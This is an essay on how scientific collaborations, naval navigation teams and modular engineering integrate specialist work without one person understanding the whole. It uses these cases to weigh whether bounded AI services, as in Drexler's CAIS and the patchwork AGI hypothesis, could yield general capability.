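# Scientific communities and distributed cognition: can specialists be integrated without a general mind?

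## The question and the concepts it needs

Modern science divides its work among specialists, and some of its largest results come from groups in which nobody has all the knowledge that the work required. Philosophers, sociologists and students of organizations have tried to explain how such groups succeed. One approach, distributed cognition, holds that people, instruments and procedures together perform some cognitive tasks, so an explanation has to cover the whole arrangement, not only the individual minds in it. The subject also bears on the question in AI research of whether a collection of specialized AI systems could do what would otherwise take a single system with a general mind.

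The ATLAS detector records particle collisions in the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the physics laboratory in Geneva, and physicists used it in the discovery of the Higgs boson. Its inner layers track particles close to the collision, a calorimeter around them measures energy, and an outer spectrometer locates muons to within 0.1 millimetres. *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* (Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2014) reports that nearly 3,000 experts at 175 independent institutions designed and deployed it over 18 years. They had no formal hierarchy of the kind that usually coordinates complex work. The choice of one component affected the choice of others, and existing expertise was not enough to settle in advance which designs would perform. The detector worked, although the study concludes that no single "systems integrator" had the knowledge to mandate the choices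 and direct the development.

Three organization researchers, not the physicists, drew that conclusion, and it is narrower than it may sound. Many people at ATLAS could presumably explain in outline what the detector does and what each main part contributes, but nobody had the detailed knowledge of every subsystem that a chief designer would have needed.

### General capability from AI services

Such cases matter for AI because if organized specialists can produce general capability, a well-organized set of bounded AI tools might produce it too. A bounded AI tool is a system built for a limited range of tasks, without open-ended goals of its own. If such tools were enough, nobody would need to build one powerful agent that pursues its own goals across every domain.

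Eric Drexler gave the fullest early statement of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Earlier work on advanced AI had mostly pictured artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that plans, acts in the world and improves itself. Drexler started instead from what AI systems do for their users. In his model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general capability belongs to a system of services rather than to any one agent.

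Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. His standard example is translation, because the task clearly begins when the system receives a text and ends when it returns the translation. A translation system could still benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology or chemistry. Drexler sees no conflict there, because he limits the task rather than the knowledge the system brings to it. How much a component knows therefore doesn't by itself show whether it is narrow.

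Services combine by using one another. A system that designs aircraft, for example, would serve its customers and use other systems for physical modelling or language. Some services would only coordinate others. Drexler expected the resulting architecture to fall between a single undivided system and a mass of tiny components. He pointed to ordinary software engineering, where developers specify a component's function, inputs and outputs, and leave its internal workings to whoever builds it.

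Something still has to send each task to the right service. Drexler pictured every task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile covering a region of that space, with broader services as larger tiles. He also suggested a possible mechanism, borrowed from neural networks, which often represent images, sentences or products as vectors (lists of numbers) whose distances reflect similarity. If a system represented tasks and services as vectors in the same space, it could pass each task to a nearby service. The online retailer Alibaba already used this kind of search to recommend products, at a scale of billions of items and customers. Drexler thought the picture would remain useful even if another technique did the matching better.

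What happens when a task falls into a gap between the tiles? This is the point on which the whole model turns, since a fixed stock of services, however large, would not be general. Drexler's answer is that developing a new service is itself a service. A metalearning system, which uses experience of past training to produce models for new tasks, might fill the gap on demand, at some cost in time, data and computation. Behind it would stand broader and slower services for AI research and development, which could search for new architectures, training methods and data. The work breaks down into recognizable jobs:

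- interpreting what the client wants and asking for clarification;
- proposing, building and testing an implementation;
- monitoring the system in use and upgrading it.

Each of these can be one service or several. In 2019, Drexler cited automated search for network designs as a working example. People still had to define the search space, and he expected that dependence on human insight to last for some time.

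The system as a whole is general because it can keep extending its own range. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he locates that ability in a "pool of functionality" that is not itself a thing or an agent, so no component needs every competence. He adds that the "C" in CAIS is meant to cover the same ground as the "G" in AGI, so anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do more has either misread the model or doubts that it is feasible. The argument depends on separating learning from competence, which come together in people. A chemist learns chemistry and then practises it with the same brain, but an AI developer can release a system that performs a task without learning anything further, while a separate development process does the learning.

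Drexler supports this partly by pointing to human organizations, which already achieve things no individual could. His example is a chemical-processing business, which needs organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Merging the daily work of all four would bring little benefit. He argues that the knowledge needed to manage across these fields overlaps only to a limited extent with the knowledge within each. If he is right, integrating the specialties is itself a specialty. One of his critics' objections is that everyone in the business is a generally intelligent human.

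AI development has also changed since 2019. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, still accepts much of the report but objects that it neglected foundation models, the large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The essay's author had taken the report to describe a separate model for each task in the economy, trained from scratch. A "specialized" service built on an adapted foundation model may have broad abilities even though its job is narrow.

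A more recent proposal is that general capability could arise without anyone setting out to build it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that this level of capability may first appear in a coordinated group of AI agents, each less than general, with complementary skills and tools. In one example, agent A divides up the work of producing a financial report, B searches for market news and company filings, C extracts the revenue and income figures, D runs code to analyse the trend, and A combines the results. None of the four could produce the report alone, much as a research institution can take on interdisciplinary problems that no single polymath could solve. A network would count as a patchwork AGI once it routinely solved tasks beyond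 each of its members across a wide enough range of domains. It could include people if the agents set the objectives and gave the people only narrow jobs, although the paper treats this as a weaker sense of the term. The paper presents the hypothesis as something safety work should prepare for, without predicting when such a network might appear.

In the financial example, agent A does all the dividing and combining. The example leaves open how general A has to be, and much of the disagreement over both proposals is about this question.

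### Two claims about integration

Integration here means making the results of different specialists fit together into one working system or one supported conclusion. ATLAS needed both, because its parts had to function as a single instrument and its measurements then had to support a claim about a particle. Collecting results is not enough, since components that are each sound may not fit together into a working detector.

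General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across many unlike tasks, including ones the learner has not been prepared for. A person can have this capacity while knowing very little outside one field. An expert on liquid argon sensors who has never studied accounting could learn it if she had to. The word "specialist" describes what a physicist has trained in and what her colleagues rely on her for, but it may describe everything a bounded AI tool can do.

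The weaker of two claims about integration is that it can succeed even if no member understands the whole, and the stronger is that it can succeed even if no member is generally intelligent. ATLAS is evidence for the weaker claim, at least if "understands the whole" means having the knowledge to direct the entire design. It is not direct evidence for or against the stronger claim, so an argument from big science to bounded AI tools has to justify moving from the weaker claim to the stronger one.

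The weaker claim bears on an older philosophical dispute over who, if anyone, knows what a large collaboration has found. John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, examined how much people rely on knowledge they cannot check. He argued that when the evidence for a result is scattered across a team, either a member can know the result by trusting colleagues, without possessing the evidence, or only the community knows it. Others have gone further. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina argues that the subject of such knowledge is irreducibly collective, and the philosopher Ronald Giere would drop the idea of a knowing subject altogether. Duygu Uygun Tunc objects that if we deny knowledge to the individual members, we must accept either that nobody learns anything from the experiment or that only some entity above the individuals does.

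The weaker claim is compatible with any of these answers, because it concerns understanding rather than knowledge of the result. A physicist may know that the Higgs boson exists without understanding how a colleague's readout electronics work.

### Why human groups cannot settle the stronger claim

Researchers can compare scientific communities that differ in size, in how they divide work, in how much they write down and in who has authority over whom. They cannot compare communities with and without generally intelligent members, because every human community has such members. Their general intelligence is therefore a confound, a second possible cause that is present whenever the first one is. When a collaboration succeeds, its organization may be the cause, or its members' general abilities may have made up for what the organization lacked.

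Suppose an engineer who designs cooling pipes notices that a neighbouring group's cables will run through the space she needs. No procedure covers the case. She reads the other group's drawings, learns enough about their constraints to see what they could give up, and persuades them to move the cables. The project recruited her for her narrow skill, and its records list her as a cooling specialist, but she solved this problem with other abilities.

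*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) illustrates the same point with a theoretical model from Google DeepMind. In its example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse scores. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, 2 / (1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the team's averages for coding and writing, so a low average in either skill keeps competence low. A coder or a writer alone gets 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and gets 5, nearly three times as much, although no member's skills have improved. Imas, Koh and Legg call this "mosaic intelligence".

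So far the model seems to favour organized specialists. But each worker also has a third score, c, for coordination, which covers things like grasping norms and communicating at low cost. It determines how large a firm can grow before output per worker starts to fall. With the constants used in the example, the best size is 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1. Coders and writers both have a c of 0.75, which gives a firm of six. If c were 0.5, the best size would be 2.5. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and coordination in the model is not the same as general intelligence. Still, the model depends on specialists having an ability to work together that is separate from their specialty. An economist can lower that ability in the model, but not in the staff of a real laboratory.

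Generally intelligent people do some jobs that don't require general intelligence, such as filling in a form, reading a dial or applying a fixed rule. A much simpler system could replace them in those jobs, so their involvement doesn't show that integration depends on general intelligence. Whether human science supports the stronger claim depends on how much of its integration consists of steps like these and how much resembles the engineer's afternoon with the cables. Judging this requires examining each mechanism separately to find out what it needs from its members, who designed it, and who repairs it when it fails.

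A mechanism for integrating specialists can require far less ability than the people operating it have, so the relevant standard is the least ability that would keep it working. Some mechanisms only require members to deliver results in an agreed format. Others require members who can argue with people from another field and come to understand what they mean.

The stronger claim is too easy to satisfy if we ignore design. No machine on an automated production line is generally intelligent, and the parts fit together every time, but engineers used their own general intelligence to work out the sequence beforehand. In Drexler's model, services that develop other services are meant to do this design work within the system, whereas a patchwork AGI might have no designer.

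A mechanism's hidden dependence on people is most likely to show when it needs repair. A routine can run for years without anyone thinking about it, until it meets a case its designers did not foresee and somebody has to work out what went wrong. A procedure that needs this kind of repair once in ten years supports the stronger claim much more than one that keeps working only because capable people patch it every day.

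## How people and instruments compute together

In 1984 Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist at a US Navy research centre, began studying how a Navy ship's crew navigates. He meant to observe individuals thinking at work, but after his first period at sea he concluded that much of the thinking took place across the team. Hutchins (1995) therefore treats the navigators and their equipment as one computing system in *Cognition in the Wild*. Navigating the ship, which he calls the *Palau*, is a far smaller undertaking than ATLAS, and an observer on the bridge can follow a number from the person who reads it to the person who uses it. An equipment failure on the way into harbour forced the crew to reorganize their work.

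### From a landmark to a line on the chart

When the ship is near land, a team of up to ten people works out its position about every three minutes, as Charles Bazerman (1996) describes in *Review Symposium*. The plotter and the bearing recorder choose three landmarks and pass the names to two pelorus operators, one on each side of the ship. At an agreed signal, each operator sights a landmark through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a hairline set against a compass scale. A gyrocompass, which finds true north without magnetism, keeps the scale aligned, so the operator can read the landmark's true bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from true north. He reports the bearing to the recorder, who writes it in the log and repeats it aloud. The plotter then sets the bearing on a hoey, a protractor with a long arm, and draws a line through the landmark on the chart.

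The ship must lie somewhere on that line. A second line, from a second landmark, crosses it at the ship's position. A third line is a check, because the lines from three accurate bearings nearly meet at a point, while a misread scale or a misheard digit usually leaves a large triangle. Toon (2014), in *Friends at last*, explains the analysis with three levels that Hutchins took from the vision scientist David Marr. At the most abstract level, the team combines one-dimensional constraints into a position in two dimensions. At the next level, the team represents the problem as bearings and lines on a chart. The last level is the physical implementation, where distributed cognition claims that the whole team and its tools carry out the procedure, rather than any one person in his head.

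The tools do much of the computing. An alidade converts a direction into a number, and a hoey converts the number back into a direction on paper. The chart then replaces a trigonometric calculation with the much easier task of seeing where lines cross. *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* (Hutchins, 2010) describes a similar shortcut for speed, the navigators' "three-minute rule". A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so 100 yards is about a twentieth of a nautical mile, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour. A ship's speed in knots is therefore roughly the number of hundreds of yards it covers in three minutes. The navigator sets a pair of dividers to the distance between two successive fixes, taken three minutes apart, and moves them to the yard scale. If the distance is 1,500 yards, the navigator drops the last two zeros and gets a speed of 15 knots without doing any division.

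The log serves as a memory, since the bearings remain on the page after the operators have turned to other landmarks. Hutchins also calls it a buffer, because the plotter can pick up a bearing when he is ready and the operators need not wait for him. It also filters out the uneven timing of the reports, leaving only the figures.

The work at any one station is fairly simple. A pelorus operator has to match a name to something on the horizon, line up a hairline, read a scale at the right moment and avoid talking over anyone else on the line. In another of Hutchins's examples, which Toon retells, Chief Richards orders a crew member named Smith to watch the depth gauge and report when the water is less than 20 fathoms deep. Hutchins compares Smith to a daemon, a background program that waits for a condition and then acts. A cheap alarm could have done Smith's job. Richards would have been harder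 to replace, since he had to realize that the depth needed watching and reorganize the team to do it.

The routine fix supports the weaker claim only in a limited sense. Nobody is aware of everything happening at a given moment, but Bazerman adds that the senior members may well understand every job and how the jobs fit together. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, attributes the team's robustness to this overlap in knowledge. Sailors move through the different positions, so they know one another's tasks and can step in to help. One person cannot do the whole job on the *Palau* mainly because there is too much to do in three minutes. On civilian ships, according to *The American Practical Navigator*, the navigator often has to both take and plot the bearings. At ATLAS, no single designer had all the necessary knowledge, and more time would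 not have changed that.

### When the gyrocompass failed

As the *Palau* was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass. The sights still worked, but their scales no longer followed true north. An operator could now report only a relative bearing, the clockwise angle from the ship's bow to the landmark. Before the plotter could draw anything, the crew had to use the magnetic compass to work out which way the bow was pointing.

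A magnetic compass needs two corrections. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north, which depends on where the ship is. Deviation is the error caused by the ship's own magnetism, and it changes as the ship turns. *How to Determine Deviation*, a Navy training text, has sailors look it up in a table posted on or near the compass. The crew's new sum was:

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

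Easterly corrections are positive and westerly ones negative, and 360° is subtracted from any total of 360° or more. In an invented example, the compass reads 020°, the deviation is 2° west and the variation is 14° east, so the ship's true heading is 20 − 2 + 14 = 032°. A lighthouse at a relative bearing of 060° then has a true bearing of 092°. A tower at a relative bearing of 340° comes to 372°, which is 012°. If someone forgets the variation, every bearing line is off by 14°, which is a sideways error of about half a mile at a distance of two nautical miles.

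Adding the terms in a different order gives the same answer but can take much less work. For landmarks sighted at the same moment, only the relative bearing differs. A person who adds all four terms for each of three landmarks does nine additions, whereas one who first finds the true heading and then adds each relative bearing to it does five. When several people shared the sum, the crew also had to settle who would look up what, who would add, and which intermediate figure to pass on.

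Hutchins describes a rather chaotic search in which the crew tried different ways of calculating and of sharing the calculation before they reached a stable arrangement. In retrospect, it looked like a solution a good designer would have proposed. Some of it came from conscious reflection, but the division of labour came mostly from individuals adapting to what their own part of the task seemed to require. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a reading guide to the chapter on this episode, stresses that nobody was working from a representation of the whole team's activity. Hutchins argues that the organization found the new arrangement before any of the crew did, though some of them may have understood it once it existed.

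This supports the weaker claim better than the routine fix does. The senior men may have understood navigation thoroughly, but the team arrived at the new division of labour without anyone having to understand it.

Nobody planned the solution, but the people who adjusted to one another had to do unfamiliar arithmetic under time pressure, keep track of what the figures meant, and change their own jobs when the work was badly shared. The episode therefore doesn't show that the stronger claim is true, that a group needs only simple parts that adjust to their neighbours. Hutchins had no crew of simpler components to compare with the people. He did simulate communities of small neural networks and found that more communication among them was not always better, so organization can matter even when the members are very simple. But those simulations tested patterns of communication and did not test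 whether the networks could rebuild a broken procedure. Hutchins later reanalysed his video recordings in *Robust Embodied Navigation* and proposed that the team's ability to adapt came partly from how navigators use their bodies, which a list of roles and messages would leave out.

The crew also had earlier work to draw on. The Navy training text uses a gyrocompass failure as its worked example, and somebody had measured the deviations and posted the table long before anyone needed it. The crew mostly improvised the organization of a known calculation. Once that is settled, the calculation requires no general intelligence. *Compasses*, a chapter from a navigation manual, describes electronic magnetic compasses that apply both corrections automatically and give a true heading. Any contribution from the crew's general intelligence came mostly during the search for that organization, and the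 study leaves open whether a system without general intelligence could have done the search.

Even the routine fix depends on intelligence that people exercised earlier. Hutchins regards the gradual accumulation of structure in charts and instruments as itself a cognitive process. He compares Western practice with traditional navigation in Micronesia, where navigators treat the canoe as stationary and the water as moving past it, and judge progress by the changing bearing of a reference island. Both traditions combine one-dimensional constraints into a position, but they represent the problem very differently. Toon points out that an analysis of how a team carries out a computation cannot explain why the team uses one representation rather than another, or how marks on a chart come to stand for places. This is a serious gap for the stronger claim, because a clever representation may be what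 makes the remaining work easy.

### Who knows the result

*Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, by Giere, observes that only the navigator of the *Palau*, and perhaps his assistant, knows the ship's position at first. The others in the pilothouse learn it when they hear it. Yet even the navigator depends on people whose work he has not seen, which Hardwig calls epistemic dependence. Hardwig argues that a person who has good reason to believe that someone else has good reason to believe a claim also has good reason to believe it, even without being able to assess the other's evidence. The plotter is in this position with each bearing, though the third line gives him a partial check. A physicist who relies on a colleague's calibration of a detector may have no comparable check, and may have to judge the colleague instead.

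In a large collaboration, members all trust one another in this way. Knorr-Cetina concludes that the experiment is the knower. Giere accepts much of the account behind that conclusion. He had spent time at Indiana University's cyclotron, a particle accelerator for studying atomic nuclei, and he argues that "Who gathers the data there?" is a poorly framed question. The accelerator, detectors, computers and staff jointly gather it, and the differences in role and status among the staff are part of how the system works. The cyclotron runs on electricity from coal mined in the western United States, but he does not count the mine as part of the system, because it makes no scientifically relevant difference to the particular output.

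Giere disagrees with Knorr-Cetina about agency. He considers the idea of a collective agent unnecessary and unhelpful, and he attributes belief and knowledge only to the human members. A person with a desktop computer can multiply ten-digit numbers quickly, and Giere counts the pair as a cognitive system, but he thinks it would defy common sense to say that the pair remembers or forgets the answer. On this reading, he can avoid part of Uygun Tunc's more recent objection, because he denies only that the system as a whole knows anything, and the physicists in it can still learn its results.

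Vaesen argues in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition* that this position is unstable. Each part of a distributed system should do something different from what the whole does, much as no single part of a watch keeps time. Vaesen divides the work of Giere's own example, the Hubble Space Telescope, into four steps: capturing data, sending it to Earth, putting it into a form people can read, and turning it into knowledge. If the purpose of the whole system is to produce knowledge, and only a human can take the last step, then one part does what the whole is meant to do. The telescope becomes a separate system that supplies data to a scientist, who does the knowing. This is the individualist picture that Giere wanted to replace.

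The objection works only if the system's output is knowledge. Vaesen allows that a whole system may produce a representation, such as an image. A position fix is also a representation, so the objection does not undermine Hutchins's analysis of the ship, whatever we decide about knowledge. Vaesen also holds that an individual scientist's reasons and judgment fully explain the act that turns data into knowledge. Hardwig's cases challenge this claim, because when no one can assess all the evidence, the explanation must also include the reliability of the scientist's colleagues and her grounds for trusting them.

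Toon doubts a different part of Giere's programme, the hope that distributed cognition will bring cognitive and social explanations of science together. Some sociologists hold that meaning is fundamentally social, while many cognitive scientists explain it by causal relations between representations and the world. Calling a laboratory a computing system doesn't settle this, because anyone who describes a computation already assumes that its symbols mean something.

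Hardwig credits a collaboration's result to an individual who trusts the other members, and Knorr-Cetina disagrees. Their dispute bears on the weaker claim because both start from cases where no member can survey all the evidence. On either view, the collaboration reached its result without any one person understanding everything behind it.

Giere's restriction bears on the stronger claim because it gives people a role that instruments cannot fill. If he is right, a group of machines alone could produce a correct position or measurement without knowing anything. That would limit what we may call knowledge, but it would not show that the machines had failed to integrate their results. Hutchins describes people and instruments alike as transforming and passing on representations, which makes it easier to imagine replacing the people but doesn't establish that simpler replacements would work.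 What a scientist does before she accepts a result is a harder practical question. Vaesen grants that this final step almost certainly divides into smaller ones. Some may resemble the plotter's third line, a check that a simple device could make. Others may require her to notice that something is wrong when no one has prepared a check for it.

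## Dividing a problem into separable parts

The *Palau*'s crew could divide the job of fixing the ship's position because its parts are easy to separate. One operator's bearing on a lighthouse doesn't depend on another's bearing on a tower, and the plotter needs only the numbers. Designing a jet engine is harder to divide, because an engineer who reshapes a blade may change the heat, vibration and load on parts that other people are designing. How independently specialists can work depends on how strongly the parts of their problem affect one another, and on whether anyone knows about those effects before the work starts.

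### Strong links inside, weak links between

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) supplied the standard way of thinking about separable parts. It calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles let through much more. The table below gives invented rates of heat flow between cubicles, per degree of temperature difference, for two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each.

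| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **A2** | 100 | – | 2 | 0 |
| **B1** | 0 | 2 | – | 100 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |

Suppose the cubicles are all the same size, A1 and A2 start at 10°C and 30°C, and B1 and B2 start at 14°C and 18°C. Each room soon settles near its own average, 20°C in room A and 16°C in room B. The rooms then drift together towards 18°C, which takes about a hundred times as long. During the drift, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. Simon's general result is that each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only in an aggregate way, here through each room's average temperature.

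If a research problem has this structure, the weaker claim could be true, because each group can ignore the details of the other groups' work most of the time and a coordinator can manage with a summary from each, much as one thermometer is enough for each room. Simon thought that organizations were usually nearly decomposable too, since most people in them deal mainly with a few superiors, subordinates and colleagues. He pointed out that very few of the systems we can imagine have this property, but he thought it was common in nature and explained why with a parable.

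### The two watchmakers

Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often call them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but he loses only the one he is working on when he is interrupted.

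Simon supposes a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Call this chance p, and let E(k) be the average number of placements it takes to get k parts together. To get there, a watchmaker must first have k − 1 parts together and then try to add one more. With probability p he loses everything and begins again, so

E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + p × E(k)

which rearranges to E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1) / (1 − p). Starting from E(0) = 0 and applying this n times gives

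E(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

Completing a ten-part assembly takes an average of 10.57 placements, so Hora needs 111 times that, or about 1,174 placements per watch. Completing a 1,000-part assembly takes about 2.3 million, so Tempus takes nearly 2,000 times as long.

Simon's own estimate was about 4,000, which he got by multiplying rough ratios that understated Hora's work. He counted about five parts per attempt. That is reasonable for an interrupted attempt, but nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts. By that count Hora would finish a watch in about 610 placements, but he needs 1,110 even without interruptions.

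Simon warned against taking the number seriously, and it depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If the chance of an interruption is one in a thousand, Tempus needs about 1,720 placements and Hora about 1,116. If nobody ever calls, Tempus is slightly faster, because dividing a job adds the work of joining the pieces. In this model, division saves time only because the work keeps being interrupted. In a research project the interruption might be a failed test or a changed requirement, and a good division limits the damage to one part.

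### Modules and the people who design them

Software engineers turned this idea into a working rule. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared a conventional and an unconventional way of dividing the same program into modules, and argued that the benefits of dividing it depend on the criterion used. Under his criterion, information hiding, each module should contain a design decision that the developers of the other modules don't need to know. A module is a part that people can change internally without changing the others, as long as they keep its interface, the agreed description of what passes between it and the other modules.

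Suppose one module stores customer records, and the other modules use a customer's name to get an address from it. Its developer can replace an alphabetical list with a faster index, and nobody else has to do anything. If the other developers had written code that searched the list directly, they would all have to rewrite that code. Under information hiding, developers are supposed to know little about one another's modules.

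Melvin Conway, a computer scientist, had already argued that an organization will produce a design whose structure copies the organization's communication structure, a thesis now known as Conway's law. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected his paper because he had not proved the thesis. The magazine *Datamation* published it in April 1968.

Colfer and Baldwin (2016) set out Conway's reasoning in *The mirroring hypothesis*. Technical components rarely work together by chance, so their designers must have communicated to agree on an interface. If two groups never talk, their parts either don't interact or interact in ways nobody planned, which may make the system fail. An organization therefore rules out some designs before anyone has considered them, because the people who would need to talk have no way to do so.

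The mirroring hypothesis is the more general claim that the structure of an organization tends to match the structure of the system it builds. In Colfer and Baldwin's example, Bob's task depends on Alice's, and Carol's task is independent of both. We should expect Bob and Alice to have some organizational tie, such as a habit of talking, a shared workplace or a common employer, while Carol needs no tie to either. The match can arise because managers group people to suit the technology, or because existing contacts between people shape the technology.

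### How often organizations and products match

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies, most of them published between 2000 and 2015. Of these, 68 examined whether organizational ties matched technical dependencies, with these results:

| Setting | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and industries (50 studies) | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
| Open collaborative projects (18 studies) | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

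Most of the open projects produced open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. Their contributors often had no lasting ties to one another. Some formed brief groups to work on one problem, others looked at the current code and changed it, and a small core of regulars worked on many modules. People seem to need fewer direct ties to coordinate their work when everyone can see and test the product.

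The other 74 studies looked at performance. In firms, organizations that mirrored their technology did well in 21 cases and badly in 6. Those that didn't mirror it did badly in 10 cases and well in 13, often because separate companies had long relationships that let them share technical problems. In another 20 cases the match was partial, usually because a firm knew about more of the system than it worked on, and all 20 did well. Colfer and Baldwin attribute this to researchers' habit of choosing successful firms to study, so it doesn't show that the strategy always works.

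In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested whether different organizations produce different designs for the same job. For each of five kinds of software, including word processors and databases, they paired a product from a large, scattered open-source community with one from a small, close-knit team, usually in a company. They traced which source files in each program call functions in other files, then calculated the program's "propagation cost", the average share of files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain. If file A calls B and B calls C, a change to C could affect all three files, a change to B could affect two, and a change to A could affect only A. That adds up to 6 effects out of a possible 9, so the propagation cost is 67%.

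The open-source product had the lower propagation cost in every pair. The largest difference was sixfold, between the financial programs (7.7% and 47.1%), and the smallest was between the spreadsheets (23.6% and 54.3%). The number of direct links does not explain these differences. The open-source spreadsheet, Gnumeric, had a denser set of direct links than its rival, but its links formed fewer long chains.

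Gnumeric's propagation cost was still much higher than that of the other open-source products, so MacCormack and colleagues checked who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes and four people about 70%, whereas the top contributor to the Apache web server had made less than 7%. Although Gnumeric was nominally open source, a close-knit group had built it. This fits the mirroring hypothesis, but the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the odd result.

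The sample is only five pairs, and the result has two possible explanations. Scattered volunteers may produce modular code because they seldom talk, or they may join only projects whose code is already modular enough to understand. The result is consistent with the review's finding that most open projects are unmirrored, because a program can have few long chains of dependency even when its contributors work on whatever modules they like.

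### When the boundaries are in the wrong place

Near-decomposability is a property of the problem, and a company cannot create it by reorganizing. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Ford and several other carmakers tried to hand the design and testing of whole modules to suppliers, hoping for lower labour costs and faster innovation. According to Colfer and Baldwin, Ford moved quickly and failed because the parts of a car depended on one another in ways the company had not worked out. Hyundai went more slowly and appeared to be succeeding. Colfer and Baldwin call this mistake premature modularization, and it accounts for all ten cases in their review of unmirrored firms that performed badly. These firms had organized themselves as if their products were already modular.

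An interface can also fail because the people on either side read it differently. Chrysler gave a supplier explicit specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windscreen wipers and left the design to the supplier. The supplier misunderstood some of the specifications, the design failed, and the two companies started over. On the second attempt, their engineers met in person and telephoned daily. The written specifications had not removed the need for people who could find out what the other side meant.

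Even a correct division of a problem can go out of date. An architectural innovation changes how a product's components connect, though the components may change little. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) studied companies that made photolithographic aligners, machines used to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Market leadership passed to a different company with each new generation of equipment. Henderson and Clark argued that established firms had built their knowledge of the old connections into their departments and routines, so they struggled to recognize that this knowledge no longer applied.

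This could happen even with excellent specialists. Suppose a machine's motor used to sit far from its lens, and a new design puts them side by side, so that the motor shakes the lens and blurs the image. The motor group and the lens group may each know their own component perfectly, but they have never needed to talk about vibration, and neither is responsible for checking for it. Colfer and Baldwin cite a more serious case, in which reliance on ties from an earlier design led to flaws that grounded two fleets of aircraft.

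One defence is to know more than the current division requires. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt found in 2001 that aircraft-engine makers kept up their knowledge of components they no longer made. The engine was modular and suppliers did much of the work, but as Colfer and Baldwin explain, the central firm still needed expertise in many technical fields to coordinate the network. This is compatible with the weaker claim, because the knowledge can be spread across the company's many engineers. But it counts against the idea that good interfaces allow everyone to forget about the other parts. A set of bounded AI tools, each limited to information about its own module, would lack this overlap.

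Dividing a problem can also produce a worse result than a single design would. Bicycle makers once assembled drive trains from different specialists' parts, until Shimano introduced an integrated one that worked better. Demand for the separate parts collapsed, and the specialist firms left the market.

### Who decides where the parts begin and end

Conway noticed that somebody must provisionally divide a system before anyone can form the groups that will design it. In the words of *How do committees invent?* (2022), a short summary of his paper, organizing a design team "means that certain design decisions have already been made". Giving the task of dividing the system to several groups doesn't avoid the problem, because someone must first decide how to split that task among them. Each group is also likely to understand the dependencies inside its own area better than those that cross into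 another.

Some of this work is mechanical. James Thompson, an organization theorist who arrived at a version of the mirroring hypothesis independently of Conway, proposed ranking people by how much they depend on one another, grouping the most interdependent together, and then clustering the groups in the same way. A simple program could do this if it had a complete table of dependencies, like the one for the two rooms. MacCormack and colleagues used software to fill in the table, but the software needed finished code to read. People can misjudge what belongs in such a table. The commercial managers who worked with MacCormack's team almost always thought their designs were highly modular, but the code rarely matched the tidy boxes on their whiteboards.

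For a new product, filling in the table is the hard part. Specialists can share some of the work if each lists what her part needs from the others, and systems engineers have formal methods for controlling the resulting interfaces. Colfer and Baldwin describe a long process in which designers map the dependencies, find out what causes them, and remove some by setting common rules. But Ford's plan failed because of dependencies that nobody had known to list. The ATLAS physicists also could not know all their dependencies in advance, and they began with a provisional division.

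Simon describes how people can find good parts of a solution without understanding them beforehand. In his example, a safe has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Blind search would take about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough. Ten people could then finish sooner by taking one dial each. Without the clicks, nobody could tell whether their own dial was right until all ten were, so even after dividing up the dials they would not know which settings to keep.

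Simon thought evolution's building blocks arose in a similar way. Chance produces many combinations, and the stable ones last long enough to become parts of something larger. MacCormack and colleagues suggest that selection may also work on open-source software, where volunteers choose among many early designs and abandon those too tangled to work on. Evolution supports the stronger claim, because it produces well-divided systems without any intelligence. But it requires an enormous number of attempts and some sign that a part is sound before the whole is finished. A collaboration that spends 18 years on one detector cannot build thousands of versions and keep the ones that work.

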